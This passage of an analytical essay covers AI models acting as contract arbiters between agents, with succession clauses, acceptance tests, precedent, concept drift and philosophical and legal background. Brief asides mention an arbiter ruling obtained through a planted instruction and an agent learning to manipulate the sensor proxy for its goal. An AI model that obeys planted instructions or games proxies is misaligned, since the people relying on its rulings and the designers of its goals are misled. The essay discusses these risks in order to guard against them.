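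The 1 percent bound has the same weakness, since it assumes that future disputes will resemble past ones. Parties rarely return to an arbiter over a question it has already settled, so the next dispute is likely to be about something new. *PromptOps* (2026) similarly notes that model judges can start to agree less with human evaluators when the cases change, even if nobody changes the model. An archive of disputes about "research" from before anyone sold synthetic patient records would not show how a new model classifies those records. The parties can add invented borderline cases to the archive. They should also keep the test secret, because a model that saw the published rulings in training could repeat them from memory.

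The test measures how closely the candidate's rulings match the old arbiter's, and some of the old rulings may have been wrong. A person should therefore read the cases where the ruling changed before rejecting a candidate over a few of them.

It makes sense to test replacement candidates from several makers, because there is only weak evidence that the next release from the same maker will be the closest match to the old arbiter. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested models on Korean customer-support conversations and found that two models from one provider agreed about as often as two from different providers. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), three Claude models agreed with each other more than three small models from different providers did, but the two groups also differed in size. Zhang and Yang found that switching to another model family was at least as disruptive as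 an update.

### Giving the successor the old rulings

A new arbiter can also read the old one's decisions. Stone requires ADRP's arbitrators to look up earlier rulings on similar agreements and either cite them or explain why the new case is different. This is difficult in the first version of the protocol, which indexes rulings by a hash of the agreement's template, so a search finds only rulings on identical templates. Somebody also has to store the written reasons, since the signed ruling contains only a hash of them.

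*CyberJurors* (2026) offers some evidence that precedents help. It compares models with human juries of 17 on online shopping disputes. Ordinary models leaned towards buyers, the opposite of what the Kleros testers found with Lemon's customers. In cases the human jurors had decided by one vote, DeepSeek V3's accuracy differed by 66.5 percentage points depending on which side had won. A system that simulated a jury and consulted past verdicts had a much smaller gap. The paper credits both features, so it's unclear how much the precedents contributed.

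A written ruling that selling synthetic records isn't research would help the hospital because the next model would only have to interpret the ruling, not decide the question again. A bad first ruling would do lasting damage, so the clause should let the arbiter depart from a precedent if it explains why.

### Cases already under way

ADRP's rules that a deal keeps its original mandate and that a past ruling survives the arbitrator's removal are sensible, but both have gaps.

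The mandate only links to SwarmSync's pool, and SwarmSync can replace the models without changing the link. A deal can therefore keep its original terms and still get an arbiter that didn't exist when the principal signed. Adding a hash of the pool's membership list to the mandate would lock the membership for that deal, as long as the listed models stayed available.

The rule on past rulings leaves them in force even if SwarmSync removed the arbitrator for taking bribes. A short period for reopening such rulings would be fairer. Appeals also need a rule on model updates. If the model is updated between the ruling and the appeal, the loser gets a second hearing from a different model, so every release becomes a reason to appeal.

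### When an arbiter disappears

Human institutions have failed in ways that a model could repeat. The National Arbitration Forum was one of the largest American providers of arbitration between companies and consumers, and many credit and loan contracts named it. In July 2009, Minnesota's attorney general sued it, alleging hidden ties to the debt-collection industry. Within days it agreed to stop taking consumer cases, but the contracts still named it.

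The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to appoint a substitute if there is a "lapse" in the naming of an arbitrator. Courts disagreed about whether this applied when the contract had named the Forum. In *Green v. U.S. Cash Advance* (2013), a federal appeals court in Chicago allowed a substitute under a payday lender's contract. In *Moss v. First Premier Bank* (2016), the federal appeals court in New York refused to allow one under a similarly worded loan contract because it read the contract as a promise to arbitrate only before the Forum, so the borrower could go to court. A sentence in each contract saying what to do if the Forum closed would have prevented years of litigation.

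At the World Trade Organization, one member could stop the others from replacing arbiters because appointments required consensus. Its Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes between countries, had seven seats and needed three arbiters for each case. The United States accused the body of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few arbiters were left to hear new appeals. A country that loses the first ruling in a dispute can still appeal, which keeps the ruling from taking effect even though no one can hear the appeal. The European Union and other members set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but it binds only those that join.

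The United States also objected to members finishing cases after their terms had ended, although the body's working rules allowed it. The parties to a contract can avoid both problems by agreeing in advance who will finish pending cases and how to appoint a replacement without the consent of whichever side gains from having no arbiter.

Contracts relied on LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, as they would on an oracle. Banks estimated what they would pay to borrow from one another, and loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars used the result. After banks were caught manipulating it, British regulators announced in 2017 that they would stop compelling banks to submit estimates after 2021. The main dollar rates ended in June 2023.

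Many old contracts had a backup only for brief interruptions. The parties often had to ask banks for quotes and, if that failed, use the last published rate, which would have turned a floating rate into a fixed one for years. The hospital's clause has a similar weakness. Its substitute takes over if the arbiter misses a deadline, but the clause doesn't cover an arbiter that changes or disappears.

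In 2020, ISDA published a standard amendment for replacing LIBOR in derivatives contracts. Any two firms that signed up to it changed all their covered contracts with each other at once. To compensate for the difference between the old and new rates, the amendment added their median gap over five years to the new rate, which was about 0.26 percentage points for three-month dollar LIBOR. In 2022, Congress passed a law to replace the rate in American contracts that had no workable backup. An institution whose model is the named arbiter in thousands of licences could use a similar amendment to replace it in all of them. Compensation would be harder, because no fixed amount makes up for a ruling that changes from "yes" to "no".

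Augur can split over one disputed answer. Challengers put down larger and larger deposits, and once a deposit reaches 2.5 percent of all the tokens, the system divides into one version for each answer. Token holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens to a version and can't move them back. This may suit a public market, but two parties to a contract would each follow the version in which they had won, and the escrow can pay only once. A contract that relies on such a system therefore has to specify in advance which version counts.

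### A succession clause for the hospital's licence

The hospital and the firm could add these paragraphs to the six they already have.

> 7. The arbiter is the open model listed in the schedule, identified by a hash of its weights, software, instructions and settings. Each principal and the escrow holder keep a copy until the licence has ended and no dispute is open. A newer version does not replace it.
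> 8. The hospital has to show that an activity is not research. If the arguments are evenly balanced, the activity counts as research.
> 9. The parties replace the arbiter if nobody can run it, if the institution listed in the schedule finds that someone can manipulate it, or if both principals agree in writing. The first substitute in the schedule that passes the acceptance test takes over without further consent.
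> 10. The test has 300 cases, which the institution keeps secret. The arbiter answers each one five times before the parties sign. A substitute also answers each one five times, and passes if its majority answer differs from the arbiter's in at most six cases, with at most four of the differences favouring the same principal.
> 11. If no substitute passes within 30 days, the institution appoints a person. If it cannot, a court does. The agreement to arbitrate does not depend on any particular arbiter or institution.
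> 12. If the principals agree on a replacement, the old arbiter still decides disputes about activities that began before the replacement. During any replacement, the escrow holder keeps the money and all deadlines stop.
> 13. Earlier rulings stand, but a principal may reopen one within 90 days of learning that someone manipulated it. The arbiter receives all earlier rulings with their reasons, and follows them or explains why it does not.

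Paragraph 8 favours the firm, so the hospital might ask for a higher price in return. A rule favouring the hospital would also work, as long as the parties choose it themselves.

The limit of six changed rulings in paragraph 10 is a compromise. A substitute that changed exactly six rulings could have a true rate of change of almost 4 percent, compared with 1 percent for one that changed none. The limit leaves some room for random variation, but an arbiter that often contradicts itself would need a higher one. Writing 300 cases for a single licence would be wasteful, so the institution would have to use the same set for many medical research licences and replace cases that leak.

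If a person reviews the model's answers and signs the awards, the schedule should list a substitute for that person too. Most deals between agents are too small for any of this. The agreement for a $250 hotel room need only name an arbiter and a substitute, allow updates to both, and let an institution appoint another if neither is available.

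## Whether naming an arbiter only moves the problem

The hospital's clause now has thirteen paragraphs, and about half of them keep the arbiter's reading of "research" steady. A sceptic could take this as proof that naming an arbiter is pointless. The parties named one because their agents' concepts might change, but an arbiter's concepts change too. In the Kleros test described on Wolters Kluwer's blog, one update reversed 11 of 99 rulings.

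Pinning the arbiter and telling it to apply the signing-day meaning won't satisfy the sceptic, because the instruction in paragraph 2 also contains vague words, such as "reasonable" and "medical knowledge". If the arbiter interprets them, the parties depend on its concepts again, and defining them would only add more words to interpret. A second arbiter appointed to interpret the clause for the first would need a third to interpret its own instructions. On this view, delegation adds a fee and a delay but leaves the parties with their original problem.

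### The pupil who adds 4

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the general form of this objection in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In one example, a teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2 and tests him on numbers up to 1000. Past 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and believes he is going on in the same way. The teacher can't refute him with the old examples, because they fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". Explanations have the same weakness. If someone explains that "Moses" means the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt, a listener can still ask who counts as an Israelite.

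Saul Kripke gave a more precise version of the puzzle in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition for small numbers and gives 5 for all others. Every earlier sum the person did fits both operations. Recalling a general instruction for adding doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the instruction in the same way.

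Pinning a model's weights and settings largely fixes what it will output, so an engineer might answer that a pinned model is different. Kripke considered a similar answer for people, that someone means addition by "plus" if they are disposed to give the sum. He objected that a disposition determines only what someone will answer, not what they should answer. A person who always forgets to carry would say that 19 + 19 is 28, and the disposition theory would count that as correct, because "plus" would mean whatever operation matches that person's answers.

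This objection is less damaging to an arbitration clause, because two parties can agree to pay according to the arbiter's answer. They should not also agree that "research" means whatever the arbiter says. A ruling that the firm won with a planted instruction would then be correct by definition, and the hospital would have no ground for reopening it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the same point about games in 1961. A scorer's decision can be final even when it is wrong, and a game with a final scorer is still different from one whose only rule is that the scorer decides.

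### Where the regress stops

Wittgenstein thought it was a mistake to suppose that every explanation needs another one behind it. An explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one that a philosopher can imagine. A signpost works if travellers who follow it normally get where they are going. They don't interpret it each time, because they have learned the custom of following signposts. Someone who is repeatedly asked to justify how they follow a rule will eventually run out of reasons and can only answer, "This is simply what I do."

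In the dispute over the hospital's licence, the arbiter answers "no" and the escrow program pays the hospital $100,000. The answer needs no further interpretation, and neither agent's view of "research" affects the payment. The dispute ends because both sides agreed in advance to act on the arbiter's answer. The two agents may still understand "research" differently, and they could dispute another product the following week.

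Wittgenstein also held that people can communicate only if they agree in their judgments as well as in their definitions. Two agents can accept a contract's definition of "research" and still apply it differently, so the sample cases that both answered when they signed are more useful than another sentence of definition.

Models can't assume they will agree on how a rule applies. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* gave five open models 56 rules for chatbots and asked whether replies in real conversations complied. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was over 85 percent. These figures look worse than they are because a single dissenter among the five counts as disagreement. If each model independently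 departed from a common answer 13 percent of the time, at least one would dissent in half of all cases.

The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and told the models how to read them, using 12 approaches adapted from law. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the models got no such instruction. The instructions therefore helped, even though the regress argument implies that they are as open to interpretation as the rules they explain. But they did not remove the disagreement, and only a few of them helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. The hospital and the firm should therefore test several wordings of paragraph 2 on sample cases before choosing one. All five models also leaned towards broad readings by default. If they read single words in the same way, a clause without instructions would favour the firm.

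### Deferring to people who know

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that people delegate meaning all the time. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but by "elm" he still meant elms, because he used the word as part of a community in which some people could tell them apart. Most buyers of gold rings can't test the metal, but by "gold" they mean what an expert would identify as gold, and they can ask one if they have doubts. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

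On Putnam's account, experts can change their minds without changing what a word covers. He imagined a piece of metal that passed every test for gold in Archimedes' time but would fail a modern one. Archimedes would have called it gold and been wrong, because people already used the word for whatever had the same hidden structure as ordinary gold. If contract terms worked this way, the parties would want their arbiter to update, because each improvement would bring its rulings closer to what the terms had always covered.

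Some disputes over terms are about facts. For example, a licence might forbid releasing records that a buyer could trace to a patient. Whether a buyer could trace them is a fact about the data, and an arbiter that knows more about tracing is more likely to get it right.

"Research" has no hidden structure, so if one version of a model counts the sale of synthetic records as research and the next version doesn't, no laboratory test can show which is correct. There are experts on the word, but their practice partly determines the answer. American rules on studies of human subjects define research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and hospital ethics boards apply that definition routinely. Tax officials apply a different one, under which a company can claim a research credit for developing a commercial product, so the firm would have a better chance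 with them.

For a word of this kind, choosing an arbiter therefore means choosing a community whose usage the parties will follow. This is still worth doing, because both sides can study that usage before they sign. But Putnam's argument gives them no reason to expect later usage to be more accurate than earlier usage.

Putnam also thought that speakers need some grasp of a word before they can defer to experts. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger hasn't learned the word "tiger". Similarly, an agent that knows too little about research to notice a doubtful case will never consult the arbiter.

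### A simple model of drift

The figures in this illustrative model are invented. The hospital's agent, the firm's agent and the arbiter start with the same yes-or-no answer to every question about "research". Each then gets one update, which independently changes its answers to 5 percent of those questions.

Without an arbiter, the agents disagree whenever exactly one of them has changed its answer:

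2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%.

An arbiter resolves every disagreement, but its answer departs from the signing-day reading in 5 percent of cases. If each agent predicts the arbiter's answer from its own concept of research, it is wrong whenever either its concept or the arbiter's has changed but not both, which is again 9.5 percent of cases. To this extent the sceptic is right, because each party now differs from the arbiter as often as the parties differed from each other before.

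The parties only go to the arbiter when they disagree, however, and this improves the results. The final outcome departs from the signing-day reading only if at least two of the three have changed their answer:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

If one party's agent decided alone, the figure would be 5 percent. The improvement depends on honest parties. A party that knows where the arbiter's answers have changed can dispute each case where the new answer favours it, even if it privately agrees with the other side. Every answer favours one of the two, so if both do this, every outcome matches the arbiter's answer and the figure returns to 5 percent.

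| Arrangement | Disagreements left unresolved | Arbiter's answers that depart from the signing-day reading | Hospital mispredicts the arbiter | Firm mispredicts the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arbiter | 9.5% | – | – | – |
| Independent arbiter | 0% | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Independent arbiter, asked about every case in advance | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Arbiter that shares the firm's updates | 0% | 5% | 9.5% | 0% |
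| Frozen arbiter, familiar kinds of case | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

A single update is optimistic for a two-year licence. If every system gets four updates, each of which changes the current answer on 5 percent of cases, an arbiter departs from the signing-day reading on

(1 − 0.9⁴) / 2 = 17.2%

of cases, and the two agents disagree on 28.5 percent. Real updates may also lean in one direction, which would favour one side.

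### Asking before acting

The easiest improvement, shown in the third row of the table, is to let the firm ask the arbiter before it builds the product whether selling synthetic records would count as research. The firm then doesn't have to predict the answer. The answer may still differ from the signing-day reading, but the firm finds out before spending any money. A human arbitrator would charge too much for this to be routine, but a model could answer a question about every new product for a few dollars a year.

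The parties have to decide how far an advance answer binds. If the arbiter could change its mind later, the firm would gain little by asking. If the answer always bound the hospital, the firm could describe its plans selectively to get a favourable one. America's tax authority gives taxpayers advance rulings on their own transactions, but they can rely on a ruling only if they described the facts correctly. The licence could adopt the same rule, give the hospital a week to reply before the arbiter answers, and log all questions so that the firm can't try twenty descriptions and disclose only the one that got the best answer.

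Asking the arbiter in advance helps least when an agent doesn't know its concept has drifted. The firm's updated agent might think the sales are obviously research and not ask. The firm could instead have it ask about every new line of business, even when the answer seems obvious.

### An arbiter that changes with one party

If the arbiter runs on the same model as the firm's agent and gets the same updates, it changes its answer on exactly the same cases as the agent. The firm then predicts every ruling correctly and wins every dispute, while the hospital is surprised as often as before. This is equivalent to a contract that lets the firm decide what "research" means. If the arbiter copies the firm's changes only half the time and otherwise changes independently, the firm still wins 75 percent of disputes. That figure doesn't include the effect of any preference the arbiter may have for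 writing like its own.

A shared update to all three systems would be harder to notice. They would change their answers together, so no dispute would arise, even though 5 percent of cases would end differently from what the principals expected when they signed. An absence of disputes is therefore weak evidence that a term has kept its meaning. People at the hospital and the firm should occasionally read a sample of cases that both agents considered clear.

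### One reader to watch

Drift is easier to detect in one arbiter than in every agent that uses the word. Fifty companies that trade with one another form 1,225 pairs, and any pair may come to disagree about "research". No company can test its partners' agents thoroughly, because they are private and their owners update them without notice. But all fifty can test a shared arbiter, for instance by running the same acceptance test after each change.

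It helps that an independent arbiter has no stake in the dispute, even if its understanding of a disputed term drifts as much as the parties' does. A firm's agent could drift towards readings that earn the firm money, because the firm chooses the updates and keeps the ones that benefit it. An arbiter whose maker has no interest in the dispute isn't under that pressure, so its mistakes should fall on both sides, although a particular update may still favour one side by accident.

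### Frozen arbiters and new cases

A frozen arbiter removes its own drift but not the parties', so each of them still mispredicts it on 5 percent of familiar cases. The model assumes that every case had an answer on signing day. Suppose instead that a fifth of cases are of kinds that did not exist then, and that a party and the arbiter extend the old concept differently in 30 percent of those. A party then mispredicts a frozen arbiter on

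0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

of cases. With an arbiter that gets updates, the figure would be 13.6 percent if the new cases were equally hard for it. Freezing still helps, but more than half of the remaining surprises come from new cases, for which there is no signing-day answer to preserve.

A frozen arbiter may also have trouble with the evidence. The firm's updated agent describes its work in its new concepts, and it may log the disputed sales under a category that nobody used when the agreement was signed. De Blanc worked through a small version of this problem, in which an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. When it learns that the corridor has five squares, it has to work out what its goal means in its new model of the corridor.

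De Blanc's program searches for the translation between the two pictures that lets each best predict the other's results. In the best of ten runs, the right-hand end of the new corridor matched the right-hand end of the old one, so the goal carried over. The new middle square had no counterpart, and the program divided it almost evenly between the old second and third squares. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the second square, standing on the new middle square would have counted as about half achieving that goal.

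After a change of concepts, an agreement probably stays clear for some cases but not for others. A clinical trial counts as research both before and after the update. The sale of synthetic records is closer to a borderline case, and since the escrow pays all or nothing, somebody has to decide whether the sale counts as research, which better translation would not settle.

De Blanc's method also needs complete access to both models of the world, and he says it is impractical for large ones. An arbiter sees only what the parties submit, so it relies on the firm to translate the firm's own categories. The clause can reduce this dependence by requiring both sides to describe the activity in ordinary terms, such as who received the data and how much they paid.

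### Commerce on the San Juan River

The parties also have to decide whether they want a term to keep its original meaning. In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied the later meaning of "comercio" in the 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, but it began from what the two states had intended when they signed. It acknowledged that this approach had led it to keep old meanings in earlier cases, such as that of "dispute" in an 1836 treaty. However, it reasoned that parties can intend a word's meaning to change, and that a court is then following their original intention when it applies the current meaning.

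An arbiter that lets the meaning of "research" follow later usage can therefore still be carrying out what the parties intended when they signed. But Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) reports that the legal scholar Marko Milanovic called the court's reasoning confused, and said that it leaves the parties having to update the word's meaning every time they apply the treaty.

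Even an evolving meaning has limits. Costa Rica argued that "comercio" covered all dealings between people, including officials' visits to riverside villages. The ICJ rejected this reading because it would have covered nearly every boat on the river and left the words "for the purposes of commerce" with almost no effect. The hospital could likewise argue that the restriction in its licence is pointless if "research" covers anything from which somebody learns something.

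The change in "commerce" had also happened in the world at large. An update to the firm's agent changes one party's private usage, and nothing in the judgment suggests this would be enough. A clause that adopts evolving meaning should name the usage it follows, such as the current practice of hospital ethics boards, and should use an arbiter that keeps up with it.

The court also recognised that a meaning can change through later conduct that amounts to a tacit agreement. This is risky when agents manage the contract. Suppose the hospital's agent approves reports on synthetic data sales for six months. The firm could argue that the hospital has accepted the sales as research, although nobody at the hospital knew about them. The parties should count later conduct as agreement only if a person on each side approved it.

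The judgment also shows that a narrow question can miss permissions found elsewhere in an agreement. The court held that free trips to school or to a doctor were not commerce, but it inferred from the treaty as a whole that villagers on the Costa Rican bank could still make them. An arbiter that may answer only whether an activity is "research" could not make a similar inference. If the activity were not research, it would have to answer "no" even if another part of the licence permitted it, so the payment terms should take those other permissions into account.

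### Doing without an arbiter

Renegotiation is the only alternative that can restore a shared understanding. It works best before money depends on the answer, because once a dispute has begun, the principals are more likely to bargain over the $100,000 than over what the word means. Both agents could answer the ten sample cases again after every update and report any changes, and the principals could then amend the licence.

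That bargaining goes better when the parties can turn to an arbiter if it fails. If both sides think the hospital has a 40 percent chance of winning, its claim is worth about $40,000, and they can settle near that figure and save the fees. If the hospital puts its chances at 70 percent and the firm puts them at 30, the hospital wants about $70,000 and the firm offers about $30,000. An advance answer from the arbiter could narrow that gap by bringing their estimates closer. Without an arbiter or a court, the side that already has the money has little reason to settle.

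An expiry date limits how long the two readings can drift apart. In the model, with an update every six months, the agents disagree on 9.5 percent of cases after six months and on 28.5 percent after two years. If the licence ran for only six months, the parties could compare their answers on new sample cases at each renewal. But the firm may build products that depend on the records, and the hospital could then raise the price at renewal. Expiry also doesn't help with duties that outlast the licence, such as deleting the records.

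The parties can also replace the disputed word with something they can measure. The ICJ did this itself when it held that carrying passengers counts as commerce if they pay more than a token price. A clause in the hospital's licence saying "the firm may not charge for data derived from the records" would have quickly settled the dispute over synthetic records. "No strikes for 90 days" would have been easier to apply than "permanent", the word that stalled Polymarket's market on peace with Iran.

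De Blanc considered the equivalent for an agent's goals, defining them by the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when its concepts change. He was dissatisfied because a reading is only a proxy for what the designer wants, and an agent may learn to manipulate it. Similarly, the firm could give away its synthetic records and charge $100,000 for "technical support". A flat ban on charging would also stop a university from asking $50 to cover the cost of sending a dataset. The court's test still leaves the meaning of "token" open to dispute.

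*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes the same trade-off in law, where clear rules adapt badly and flexible standards depend on institutions that guard against misreading. The hospital and the firm could use both. An activity would count as research if the firm publishes the results within a year and charges nothing, and would not count if the firm sells data for more than it costs to supply. The arbiter would decide everything in between. It would have fewer but harder cases, and its answers on them would probably change more often than the 5 percent in the model.
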